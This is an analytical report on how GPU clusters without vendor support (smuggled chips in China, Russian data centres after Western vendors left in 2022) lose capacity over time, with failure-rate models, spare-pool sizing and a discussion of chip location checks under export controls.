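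In an air-cooled server, technicians can replace a fan with common tools, and a cooling fault usually affects one machine. Liquid cooling adds pumps, pipes, valves and plates that carry coolant over the chips. A leak can damage electronics, and deposits can narrow the coolant channels and make chips overheat. If the coolant stops flowing and no backup pump takes over, the whole rack has to shut down.

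The connections between GPUs are another weak point. The GPUs in a rack exchange data through shared switches and thousands of cables, all of which need compatible firmware. The owner of a single NVL72 rack may have to stop all 72 GPUs to find a fault in these connections, and has no second rack for comparison or parts. With ten eight-GPU servers, an owner can switch off a faulty server and keep the other 72 GPUs working.

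Meta's experience with its Blackwell racks is probably the best evidence for Huang's argument. Meta cut interruptions there from about 1,000 to 11 a day per 8,000 GPUs, which for a 72-GPU rack works out at

1,000 × 72/8,000 = 9 interruptions a day

11 × 72/8,000 ≈ 0.1 interruptions a day, or one every ten days

Meta had thousands of GPUs to help it track down the causes. A smuggler's customer with one or two racks would have far less data and no access to Nvidia's engineers, and could stay much closer to the initial rate for a long time. It is unclear how much of the improvement depended on Nvidia's help. A skilled owner could run similar stress tests to find unreliable links.

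Four of DePue's six models match the GB200 or GB300, which Nvidia mainly sells in racks. But Chinese companies can rent racks abroad instead of smuggling them. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, rented 32 GB200 racks from an operator in Jakarta. Renting leaves repairs to the operator, who can get support if the chips arrived lawfully.

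According to Eastland, a Commerce Department rule from November 2026 takes a first step towards blocking Chinese firms from remote clusters that could train advanced models. More of those firms may then turn to smuggled hardware and have to maintain it themselves. The evidence so far suggests that eight-GPU servers would be a safer choice for them than racks. The Shanghai documents show that a rack can reach China, but no public evidence shows one running there reliably.

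### Location checks and remote disabling

Nvidia can refuse to service a smuggled GPU, but it says it cannot switch one off. When it announced the software that became Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, Nvidia wrote that its GPUs have no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. Customers install the software themselves, and it sends data on the health, configuration and location of their GPUs to Nvidia's cloud service.

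Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia had developed a way to estimate a GPU's location from its operating data and network delays. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs wrote that the program can't disable a GPU or change how it works, and doubted that an optional tool would do much against smuggling.

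The software was originally optional, but by early November 2026 Nvidia reportedly required Southeast Asian cloud providers to enrol if they wanted official partner status. On 30 November it extended the requirement to all its specialised AI cloud customers outside the US. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says the software covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs and that Nvidia also plans physical inspections. Nvidia says it has tens of millions of GPUs in approved countries, so coverage is probably below 1%.

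A location check can use the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away:

10 ms / 2 × 200 km/ms = 1,000 km

A server in Singapore could use a chip's reply time to confirm that the chip is still in neighbouring Malaysia, because a reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is in China, since ordinary network delays can also slow replies.

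The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make such checks compulsory. TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* quotes the original text, which gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on covered chips before export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The bill would also require manufacturers to report credible information about diversion.

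By November, the Senate had included the bill in its annual defence legislation, but the White House had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December, the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to keep the bill in the final package, which Congress had not yet passed. Eastland describes the requirement as either location tracking or inventory monitoring that can prevent diversion, which may allow software like Fleet Intelligence.

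None of these accounts describes a requirement for remote disabling. The bill would require the Commerce Department to study further safeguards against misuse and diversion, and a later rule could go beyond location checks. The location checks would apply to chips before export, so they would do little about smuggled GPUs already running in China, but they could make new machines and spare parts harder to obtain.

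Even without a disabling function, US proposals to track exported chips have made Chinese authorities suspicious. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

A remote shutdown function would be a much greater threat to an owner cut off from Nvidia's support than the loss of repairs, because it could stop every affected GPU at once. Owners who suspect that a new driver or firmware version could shut down the machine or report its location might also keep the old version, despite its bugs and security holes.

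## Russian data centres after Western vendors withdrew

Russian companies that bought GPU clusters lawfully had access to Nvidia's support, unlike smugglers' customers in China. Within about eight months of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the Russian companies had lost Nvidia's sales, service and local offices.

### What stopped in 2022

| Vendor | What it stopped in Russia | When in 2022 |
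|---|---|---|
| Intel | Driver downloads and shipments, then business operations | February, April |
| Dell | Sales, service and support, then its offices | February, August |
| HPE | Shipments, then the rest of its business | Soon after the invasion, June |
| Nvidia | Sales, then software licences, then all activities | March, July, October |
| AMD | Sales and distribution | By late March |

Dell was the most explicit about ending support for existing customers. A spokesperson told Reuters that Dell had decided in February not to "sell, service or support" products in Russia (Cyprus Mail, 2022). The owner of a year-old Dell server therefore lost repairs it had probably already paid for. Intel announced that it was halting shipments, and AMD (2022) that it was halting sales and distribution. CRN's *HPE Shuts Down Russia, Belarus Operations Over Ukraine War* reports that HPE also suspended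 shipments, then waited 90 days before deciding to leave. Halting shipments cuts off replacement parts as well as new machines, even for hardware under warranty.

Nvidia stopped sales in Russia on 4 March but kept its office open, telling Bloomberg (2022) that this was to support employees and their families. Mezha (2022), citing the Russian edition of Forbes, reports that the staff had shrunk from more than 300 to about 240, mostly engineers, by the time Nvidia announced the office's closure on 30 September. Nvidia offered to move them to other countries.

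In August 2022, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export A100s and H100s, or technology to support them, to China and Russia, according to WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China*. Nvidia had no sales to Russian customers at the time.

Losing a software licence can make a GPU less useful even when the hardware still works. In *Nvidia no longer sells cloud gaming software licenses to Russian companies*, Andreikovets relays a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant about GRID, software that divides a server's GPUs among several users. A cloud gaming server with two Nvidia cards could host eight players with a licence, but only two once it expired. Kommersant also expected problems for the supercomputers of Sber (Russia's largest bank), the internet company Yandex and the telecoms operator MTS. These problems were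 probably smaller, because large training jobs use whole GPUs.

Some of the vendors' expertise stayed in the country. A deputy industry minister said Russian producers had offered jobs to most of Dell's research specialists and support engineers in Moscow and St Petersburg. Such engineers would know the machines well but would no longer have Dell's parts or internal tools.

### Blocked and restored downloads

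Intel began blocking driver downloads from Russian internet addresses on 25 February 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Quietly Resumes Russia Support, Unblocks Software Downloads (Updated with Microsoft Comment)* (2023), users got round the block with VPNs, which disguise a computer's location, or found copies on file-sharing networks and forums. Drivers from forums are a poor substitute for official downloads in a data centre because somebody may have tampered with them.

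Intel partly restored access to its drivers in late 2022, saying that driver updates were part of its warranty obligations. Its automatic update tool worked, but downloading a driver directly required registration, which users at Russian addresses couldn't complete. An operator that keeps its servers off the internet would need the direct downloads.

Intel's downloads recovered, but its Russian business had no revenue in 2023 and only one remaining employee, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Russia reports zero revenue in 2023*.

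Nvidia's drivers seem to have remained available for most of the period. In October 2024, *Nvidia blocks access to video card driver updates* (Volokita, 2024) reported that users in Russia and Belarus could no longer download drivers for GeForce gaming cards without a VPN. Access returned the next day. *Users in Russia and Belarus Can Again Download Nvidia Drivers* (www1.ru, 2024) presumes that a technical error was the cause, though Nvidia did not comment. Users complained about losing access, which implies that the downloads had worked until then, more than two and a half years after Nvidia stopped sales. Data centre drivers were probably available too, unlike DGX firmware.

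### The clusters Russia already had

Five large GPU systems were running when the vendors left. The table gives their measured speed in petaflops and their place in the November 2021 TOP500, a worldwide ranking of supercomputers.

| System | Owner | In service | GPUs | Petaflops | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christofari | Sber | 2019 | V100 | 6.67 | 72 |
| Lyapunov | Yandex | December 2020 | 1,096 A100 (40 GB) | 12.81 | 40 |
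| Chervonenkis | Yandex | June 2021 | 1,592 A100 (80 GB) | 21.53 | 19 |
| Galushkin | Yandex | June 2021 | A100 | 16.02 | 36 |
| Christofari Neo | Sber | 2021 | More than 700 A100 (80 GB) | 11.95 | 43 |

The GPU numbers come from Yandex's *Supercomputers*, Mynavi News' *ロシア大手ITサービス「Yandex」のデータセンター2拠点がドローン攻撃で損傷* (2026) and DatacenterDynamics, and the ranks from ICT.Moscow's *Russia Climbs to No.8 in Global Ranking of Supercomputers for Aggregate Performance* (2021). Galushkin has about 1,200 GPUs if they perform like those in Chervonenkis. The four A100 systems together would then have about 4,600, a little more than a quarter of the number Meta used to train Llama 3.

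Sber depended on Nvidia more than Yandex did. TOP500 lists both Sber systems as built from Nvidia's DGX servers, so Sber relied on Nvidia for the whole machine. Yandex's employees designed the servers for Chervonenkis and Galushkin, according to Vedomosti's *Россия поднялась на девятую строчку в мировом рейтинге суперкомпьютеров* (2021). Yandex presumably had the drawings, knew the suppliers of the ordinary parts, and needed Nvidia mainly for the GPUs and their software.

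Part of the lost support would have expired anyway. If Yandex's GPUs had Nvidia's usual three-year warranty from the month they entered service, Lyapunov lost 21 months of cover in March 2022, and the other two systems lost 27. By mid-2024, Yandex would have had to pay for an extension even if Nvidia had continued to support it.

### How the clusters have run since

Chervonenkis has fallen steadily in the TOP500, from 79th in June 2025, according to The Moscow Times (2025), to 101st a year later. By then Galushkin was 134th and Lyapunov 161st, according to CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026).

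The three systems have fallen in the TOP500 because other countries have built faster machines, and their ranks don't show whether the hardware has deteriorated. The list keeps a system's old result until the owner submits a new one. All three still have their 2021 scores, so Chervonenkis could have the same rank even if half its GPUs had failed.

In March 2022 Yandex told investors that its data centre capacity and other critical technology would last for at least 12 to 18 months, as quoted in Light Reading's *Arm cuts itself off from Russia, joining Intel and AMD*. That period ended in September 2023. Three years later, Valery Stromov, who runs Yandex's voice assistant business, described a system in which servers answer users' requests by day and some switch to training models at night. So Yandex still had a large working fleet, though Stromov did not say how many of the servers dated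 from before 2022.

These statements contain no uptime figures or counts of failed and replaced GPUs, so they are compatible with very different failure rates. At the 0.4% a year that Delta's operators measured for A100s, Chervonenkis would have permanently lost about 29 GPUs between March 2022 and October 2026. At 3% a year, the rate derived from interruptions in Meta's later H100 job, the loss would be

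1,592 × (1 − 0.97^4.6) ≈ 210 GPUs

or 13%. Yandex could hide either loss from outsiders by running slightly smaller jobs. It could also refill its servers by cannibalisation. Chervonenkis has 199 servers with eight GPUs each, so taking four of them apart would supply enough GPUs to cover the lower estimate.

Reports of wider equipment failures concern power and cooling equipment rather than AI chips, though such failures can still stop a GPU cluster. In April 2026, Ukraine's foreign intelligence service said that worn-out equipment had affected about 20% of Russia's commercial data centres, according to UNN's *Collapse is imminent* (2026). Ukraine is at war with Russia, and the service attributed the figure to unnamed market participants. The failing parts were batteries, diesel generators and cooling systems, some 10 to 15 years old. Chinese and Russian substitutes did not always fit the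 existing installations.

### The drone strikes of October 2026

On 8 October 2026, Ukrainian drones set fire to the Yandex data centre in Sasovo that housed the supercomputers Chervonenkis and Lyapunov. Three days later they hit the Yandex data centre in Vladimir that housed a third, Galushkin, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» сообщил о сохранности суперкомпьютеров после атак ВСУ* (2026). Because the resulting outages are war damage, they are not evidence of how GPUs age without support.

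Accounts of the damage conflict. Cyprus Mail's *Russia's Yandex says unclear whether data centre can be restored* (2026) reported that Yandex at first could not say whether the equipment in Sasovo was recoverable. The publication T-invariant then claimed that soot had entered the servers through Yandex's outside-air cooling system and caused widespread short circuits. It estimated that cleaning would take up to half a year and replacing damaged A100s would take years, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026). Later in October, Yandex announced that all three supercomputers had survived and that it was moving them to new sites, but it gave no date for restarting them.

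Only Yandex can inspect the machines, but it has an interest in reassuring its customers. Both accounts may be partly right, since a server can survive a fire and still need months of cleaning. Soot can corrode electronics slowly, so failures may come only years later, as they did on Titan.

From now on it will be hard to tell whether a Yandex GPU failed because of age, soot or the move. Failures in Sber's two systems would be easier to explain. Those systems are in Skolkovo, near Moscow, according to UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers*, and the Sber site that drones hit on 14 October was in Balakovo.

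### Imports and rented capacity

Russia responded to the vendors' exit by legalising parallel imports, which are goods brought in without the maker's permission. Ordinary processors kept arriving in large quantities. Tom's Hardware reports that Russian entities bought up to $1.7 billion worth of Intel and AMD chips in 2023, after both companies had stopped selling in Russia. A data centre owner who needed a new server processor could probably get one, but without a warranty.

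Some restricted GPUs also seem to have arrived. Fortune (2022) reported that the US cut Russia off from the H100 before its launch. But a new data centre in the Samara region, owned by the cryptocurrency miner Intelion, was to install 750 H100s, according to Mediafax's *Rusia a început construcția unui centru de date gigant în Moscova*. At Nvidia's rating of 67 teraflops each, they would have a theoretical peak of about 50 petaflops, compared with 29 for Yandex's Chervonenkis. One such purchase would therefore add far more computing power than Yandex is likely to have lost through broken A100s.

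New H100s are little use as spare parts for A100 servers, because an H100 module doesn't fit an A100 baseboard. To restore an A100 server, its owner needs another A100, and the second-hand units on sale in China had become scarce and expensive by 2026.

Most estimates of delays concern repairs of war damage. Mikhail Klimarev, who heads the activist group Internet Protection Society, said he was unsure whether Yandex could make its repairs "in half a year, a year, or even at all". KSAT's *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026) reports that he blamed both the sanctions and the worldwide shortage of advanced chips. Notizie.it's *Droni ucraini colpiscono data center russi* repeats Kommersant's estimate of up to six months for sites with 11% of Russia's data centre capacity.

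Companies have also looked for capacity abroad, mainly in Kazakhstan. The Kyiv Independent's *Russian companies seek foreign data center capacity after Ukrainian strikes* cites a Kommersant report from November 2026 that demand had risen noticeably and that customers occupied nearly 90% of Russia's cloud resources. Some firms had begun moving services abroad, while others wanted only a backup there. TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* (2026) reports that Moscow had only about 50 megawatts of unused data centre capacity. Ukrainian strikes caused the increase in demand, but renting abroad also means Russian firms don't have to repair the hardware themselves.

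### Lost support and lost purchases

Yandex's co-founder Arkady Volozh now runs Nebius, a Dutch company that can still buy Nvidia's latest chips. Its first supercomputer started in a converted Yandex data centre in Finland. In June 2025, The Moscow Times reported that Nebius's second supercomputer had a theoretical peak of 338 petaflops, 11.5 times that of Chervonenkis.

Lost repairs can't explain such a large gap between Yandex and Nebius. Even at a failure rate of 9% a year, the figure derived from the Llama 3 log, Chervonenkis would still have had about 65% of its GPUs in October 2026, so full vendor support would have made it at most one and a half times as powerful as it was then. Most of what Yandex missed was new hardware, although access to capital may account for part of Nebius's lead.

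The wider shortage of computing power in Russia also has more to do with purchases than with repairs. In Computer Weekly's *In conflict*, a director at the Russian IT company Axoft says the shortage arose because foreign cloud providers and equipment makers left and their customers moved to Russian data centres, which could not expand quickly enough. The cost of a data centre rack rose from 100,000 roubles before 2022 to more than 150,000.

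Over time, however, the loss of support becomes more serious because Russian owners cannot buy new chips. They have to keep their A100s running longer than companies that can replace them after five years, possibly before they wear out. In those later years, failures may become more frequent and new versions of CUDA may no longer support the A100. New versions already don't support the V100s in Sber's older Christofari.

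## A worked example: a 16,384-GPU cluster that gets no replacements

Take a cluster the size of the one that trained Llama 3, with 16,384 GPUs in 2,048 servers, and suppose that its owner can never get another GPU. If the failure rate stays constant, the number of GPUs still working after t years is

N(t) = N0 × exp(−f(1 − r)t)

where N0 is the number at the start, f is the yearly rate of faults that need a new part, and r is the share of those faults that technicians manage to repair anyway.

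The highest value of f in the table is 9.1%, the rate at which faulty GPUs and memory interrupted the Llama 3 run. This value is deliberately pessimistic, since many of those GPUs probably went back into service. The 3% value comes from the same calculation for Meta's later job, and 0.4% is the rate at which Delta's operators replaced A100s.

| Faults needing a part, per year | Share repaired | GPUs after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
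|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.1% | None | 14,960 | 12,470 | 10,390 |
| 9.1% | 70% | 15,940 | 15,100 | 14,290 |
| 3% | None | 15,900 | 14,970 | 14,100 |
| 3% | 70% | 16,240 | 15,950 | 15,660 |
| 0.4% | None | 16,320 | 16,190 | 16,060 |

A repair share of 70% is optimistic. HBM caused 72 of the 220 interruptions used to calculate the 9.1% figure, so a workshop that could fix everything except HBM would repair 67% of failures. The formula also gives repaired GPUs the same failure rate as new ones, but Vivo's engineers found that repaired machines were more likely to fail again.

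Even so, repair could help a lot. In the table, a cluster with the 9.1% rate and good repairs keeps slightly more GPUs than one with the 3% rate and no repairs.

### Moving GPUs between servers

The number of working GPUs overstates what the owner can use, because large training jobs normally need servers with all eight GPUs. At the 9.1% rate, 91.3% of GPUs still work after a year, but the share of servers with eight working GPUs is only

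0.913^8 ≈ 48%

That leaves about 990 complete servers. Another 7,050 working GPUs are in servers with at least one failed GPU. If technicians take some of these servers apart to replace the failed GPUs in others, they can bring the total to about 1,870 complete servers. The table gives the number of complete servers if technicians make no repairs.

| Yearly rate | 1 year, GPUs left in place | 1 year, GPUs pooled | 5 years, GPUs left in place | 5 years, GPUs pooled |
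|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.1% | 990 | 1,870 | 50 | 1,300 |
| 3% | 1,610 | 1,990 | 620 | 1,760 |
| 0.4% | 1,980 | 2,040 | 1,750 | 2,010 |

After five years at the highest failure rate, 63% of the GPUs would still work, but an owner who never moved GPUs between servers would have almost no complete servers. This calculation assumes that GPUs fail independently. In practice, some servers run hotter or have other faults that damage several GPUs, so failures would cluster and more servers would stay complete.

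Pooling takes about 1,000 moves in the first year at the 9.1% rate, or 20 a week, if technicians take apart the servers with the most dead GPUs. For each move, they have to shut down two servers, remove the heatsinks, seat the module on its connectors without bending a pin, and test the result. They may also end up with mismatched firmware that they can't update. But the moves would be worthwhile even if one in ten ruined a module, because the owner would lose 100 GPUs and bring about 7,000 back into large jobs.

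The University of Illinois limited the disruption on Blue Waters, an older supercomputer with 4,228 Nvidia K20X GPUs. *Blue Waters System and Component Reliability*, by Bode, King and colleagues, describes how technicians left failed machines switched off until their number passed an agreed limit. They then replaced the affected boards in one session, at most once a week, while the rest of the system kept running.

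### Other parts that can run out

The stock of each part shrinks at its own rate, and the number of working servers depends on whichever part is scarcest relative to what each server needs. A server needs eight GPUs and one baseboard. Taking a server apart for its GPUs also frees its baseboard, so baseboards become the limit only if they fail at a higher yearly rate than GPUs.

Ordinary parts should cause less trouble. Over about eight years, 1,042 of the 201,568 memory sticks in Blue Waters failed, as did 140 of its 57,930 processors. At those rates, 2,048 servers with 32 memory sticks and two processors each would lose around 40 sticks and one processor a year. Newer parts may fail at different rates, but an owner could buy several times that many replacements from other suppliers.

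When a cheap part in the cooling system fails, it can stop more machines than a failed GPU. In Blue Waters, each external cooling unit served four cabinets. The pump gaskets degraded and leaked refrigerant, and the valve controls needed frequent maintenance. After ten interruptions, the operators replaced every gasket and valve arm before more could fail.

Blue Waters also shows that owners on good terms with a vendor can run out of parts. The manufacturer, Cray, had stopped making such systems more than five years earlier, and its parent company HPE no longer stocked replacements. Instead, HPE sent complete racks retired by other customers to Illinois, and technicians took parts from them. When two-terabyte drives became unavailable, technicians installed eight-terabyte drives and left the extra space unused. A cut-off owner can do much the same but has to find and pay for the retired racks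 itself.

### Sizing a spare pool

*LLM360 K2* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a real spare pool. The team trained a 65-billion-parameter model on 480 A100s in 60 servers and kept four more servers in reserve. Hardware problems occurred almost every week, and each time the team replaced the failed server with a spare.

Four spares were enough because Nvidia hosted and maintained the cluster. If each weekly fault had permanently removed a server, the spares would have run out in about a month.

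In the 16,384-GPU cluster, the same proportion would mean 128 spare servers and 1,920 in use. With pooled GPUs and no repairs, the reserve runs out after

ln(2,048 / 1,920) / 0.091 ≈ 0.71 years

or eight and a half months. If the technicians don't move GPUs, every dead GPU takes a whole server out of use and the reserve runs out eight times as fast.

| Yearly rate | Reserve lasts, GPUs pooled | Reserve lasts, GPUs left in place |
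|---|---|---|
| 9.1% | 8.5 months | 1 month |
| 3% | 2.2 years | 3 months |
| 0.4% | 16 years | 2 years |

It makes more sense to size the reserve for a single job than for the life of the cluster. To run a three-month job at constant size, the owner needs to set aside a share of

1 − exp(−0.091 × 0.25) ≈ 2.2%

or about 370 GPUs at the highest rate. A margin for bad luck raises this to about 410 GPUs, or 52 servers. The owner needs further spares to stand in for machines that are only temporarily out of service, which on Delta would have taken about 5% more GPUs. For the next job, the owner can start with a slightly smaller cluster and set aside a new reserve.

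Training software can usually adapt to an awkward number of servers. Liu and colleagues split each copy of their model across four servers and trained 15 copies in parallel. A batch of 2,048 text samples doesn't divide evenly by 15, so the team used 2,040 and saw no ill effects. If their reserve had run out, they could presumably have dropped one copy and continued with 14. The cluster would then have shrunk by four servers at a time, even if only one had failed.

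### When GPUs wear out together

A constant rate means that a five-year-old GPU is no more likely to fail next month than a new one. To drop that assumption, replace f × t in the formula with the cumulative hazard H(t), which adds up the failure rates of all the months so far:

N(t) = N0 × exp(−(1 − r)H(t))

Titan, the Oak Ridge supercomputer whose GPUs failed when a resistor corroded, shows how much H(t) can differ from a straight line. Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues, in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*, report failures per day or week, converted here to yearly rates:

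| Period | Failures | Share of GPUs per year |
|---|---|---|
| First two years | One a week among 18,688 GPUs | 0.3% |
| Peak, around 2016 | 12 a day among 18,688 GPUs | 23% |
| After the replacements, remaining old GPUs | Five a day among 9,188 | 20% |
| After the replacements, new GPUs | One a day among 9,500 | 4% |

In its first two years, Titan failed less often than the once a day its operators had expected. Its failure rate began to rise in July 2015, and the scale of the problem became apparent only in April 2016.

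Suppose the 16,384-GPU cluster loses 0.3% of its GPUs a year for three years, then 20% a year for two. It would have 16,240 GPUs after three years and 10,880 after five. The five-year figure is close to the 10,390 that the formula gives for a constant 9.1% a year, but the losses come much later. An owner who extrapolated from the first three years would expect to have 16,140 GPUs after five years, over 5,000 too many.

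Nvidia played a large part in rescuing Titan. With Cray and the laboratory, it traced the failures to a manufacturing fault on the card, outside the GPU chip. Wang, Oral and colleagues report in *Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System* that the resistors were not sulphur-resistant. Silver sulphide formed on them and eventually broke the circuit.

Nvidia also used the GPUs' age, position and past heat exposure to predict which would fail next. At the peak, its model predicted more than 90% of the failures. By then Nvidia had stopped making the K20X, and the GPUs could not all be replaced. Replacements for 9,500 GPUs had been found or newly made by July 2017.

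Min and colleagues counted only 4,220 failures among Titan's older GPUs, so technicians must have removed at least about 5,000 that had not yet failed. The 22% failure rate in that study therefore understates the share of GPUs Titan would have lost without replacements.

A cut-off owner could build a similar prediction model from its own temperature and failure records, but it would have no new GPUs to install, so finding the cause of the failures might help more. Zimmer and colleagues say that technicians could not easily repair the component, but a Shenzhen workshop that replaces parts on circuit boards every day might be able to. The repair share r could then be high for this fault, but it would be close to zero if HBM wore out.

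The laboratory also changed how its scheduler assigned GPUs, which needed no parts. The scheduler had been mixing old and new GPUs in the same jobs. The laboratory calculated that a job on 4,000 old GPUs would fail every 11 hours on average, and one on 4,000 new GPUs every 57 hours. The staff put the new GPUs at the top of the scheduler's list, from which large jobs usually drew their machines. They had considered moving the GPUs to group the new ones together, but old GPUs would have failed sooner in hotter positions, and the number of moves was impractical.

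Large jobs' share of the failures from uncorrectable memory errors fell from about 55% to below 45% in the autumn of 2017 and to 32% in early 2018. Changes in the workload may explain part of the drop. An owner without replacements could rank its GPUs by age, temperature and past errors and give the best ones to the largest jobs.

### The same GPU in another building

Blue Waters used the same GPU model as Titan, and most of its GPUs came from the same manufacturing batch. Yet Bode and colleagues report only 123 replacements:

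123 / (4,228 GPUs × 8 years) ≈ 0.4% a year

GPU faults became somewhat more frequent as the machine aged, but the rate was nearly flat from 2018 to 2021. Slides by Bode and colleagues (2021) show that a reboot resolved another 231 faults. Counting every GPU fault as a dead GPU would have overstated the losses almost threefold.

It's unclear why the two machines fared so differently. The sulphur that corrodes silver usually comes from the air, so conditions in the two buildings may have mattered. The mechanical assembly of Titan's GPUs was also reworked twice before the work on their circuit boards, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The GPU model alone is a poor guide to how long a cluster will last.

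A GPU's position within a machine also affects how long it lasts. The blog post *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* gives survival rates for Titan's GPUs, read off a graph. More than 95% of the best-cooled third survived three years. After six years, over 90% were still working in the coolest positions, but only a little over 60% in the warmest. The six-year figures correspond to average losses of about 1.8% and 8.5% a year. The 9.1% rate is therefore conceivable as a long-run average for GPUs with a serious defect, but it is probably too high for the Llama 3 cluster's first months.

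### Running the GPUs more gently

Tom's Hardware quotes an anonymous Google architect who recommends using GPUs less to make them last longer. Failures on Titan correlated with both heat and use, which gives this advice some support.

But lighter use doesn't prevent every kind of failure. Wang and colleagues note that the resistors in Titan's GPUs could fail while the GPUs were idle, as long as current flowed through the resistors. Spare GPUs would have been safer with the power off. On Blue Waters, GPU use dropped substantially in 2020 but the failure rate stayed about the same, and Bode and colleagues conclude that the failures were related to age rather than load.

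Slowing the GPUs also costs computing power immediately. Over five years, a GPU in a cluster with the 9.1% rate delivers on average

(1 − exp(−0.091 × 5)) / 0.091 ≈ 4.0 years of work

Suppose that the owner lowers the power limit, which makes the GPUs 10% slower and halves the failure rate. The average is then

0.9 × (1 − exp(−0.0455 × 5)) / 0.0455 ≈ 4.0 years of work

Halving the failures only makes up for the work lost to the slowdown. At a 3% failure rate, a GPU at full speed delivers 4.6 years of work over five years, while a GPU that ran 10% slower and never failed would deliver 4.5. An owner with a five-year horizon is better off running reliable GPUs at full speed, unless a lower limit reduces performance very little or saves enough electricity to justify the loss. Running GPUs slower makes more sense for an owner that expects to depend on them for a decade.

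Moving old GPUs from training to inference (running finished models for users) is more promising. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* suggests using GPUs to train large models for two years, then to answer users' requests in real time for two more, and finally to run less urgent batch jobs. This schedule is meant to get the most money out of a GPU, but it also suits a cluster with broken parts. Many models fit on one to four GPUs, so a server with seven working GPUs is still useful, and a failure interrupts only one copy of the model. After a year at the 9.1% rate, the owner could use most of the 7,050 GPUs in incomplete servers this way without moving any of them.

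### Attrition compared with growth elsewhere

If a rival starts with the same number of GPUs and doubles its stock every year, it has 32 times as many after five years. The cut-off owner has 63% of its original stock at the 9.1% rate, which widens the gap by a further factor of

1 / 0.634 ≈ 1.6

to about 50. Put another way, the owner loses as much ground to broken GPUs in five years as it loses to the rival's growth in eight months. The table repeats the calculation for slower and faster growth.

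| Rival's yearly growth | Gap after 5 years, no failures | Gap at 9.1% a year | Extra delay from failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 8 | 12 | 13 months |
| 2 times | 32 | 50 | 8 months |
| 2.5 times | 98 | 154 | 6 months |

At a 3% failure rate, failures widen the gap by a factor of only 1.2, however fast the rival grows. The comparison counts GPUs, so it leaves out improvements in the chips the rival buys. Including those improvements would make failures matter even less.

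At the 9.1% rate, the cut-off owner loses about 6,000 GPUs in five years, which is also small compared with the largest fleets. Epoch AI estimated in its analysis of hardware failures that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon together then had the equivalent of more than two million H100s. The loss is about 0.3% of that total.

A ban on new chips therefore starts to widen the gap as soon as rivals install their next clusters, while denying repairs takes much longer to matter. At the 9.1% rate, a cluster takes about three years to lose a quarter of its GPUs and nearly eight to lose half, by which time new versions of CUDA may no longer support the chips. At 3%, losing a quarter takes almost ten years. A defect like Titan's could speed up the losses, but neither the owner nor the government that imposed the controls could plan on it.

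The cluster can also still do most of what it could when new. In the pessimistic case, 10,390 GPUs remain after five years. The 54 days of Llama 3 training that Meta logged would take about 85 days on them, if they were pooled and ran the job as efficiently. Denying repairs would do little to stop the owner from training a model of that size, though such a model would probably be far behind the best ones by then.

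For a whole country, the size of the stock also depends on how many new chips still get in. Even at the 9.1% rate, about 42,000 of China's smuggled chips would fail in a year, compared with the 280,000 that arrived in 2025 by Epoch AI's median estimate. The stock would start to shrink only if enforcement cut smuggling by about 85% from its 2025 level.
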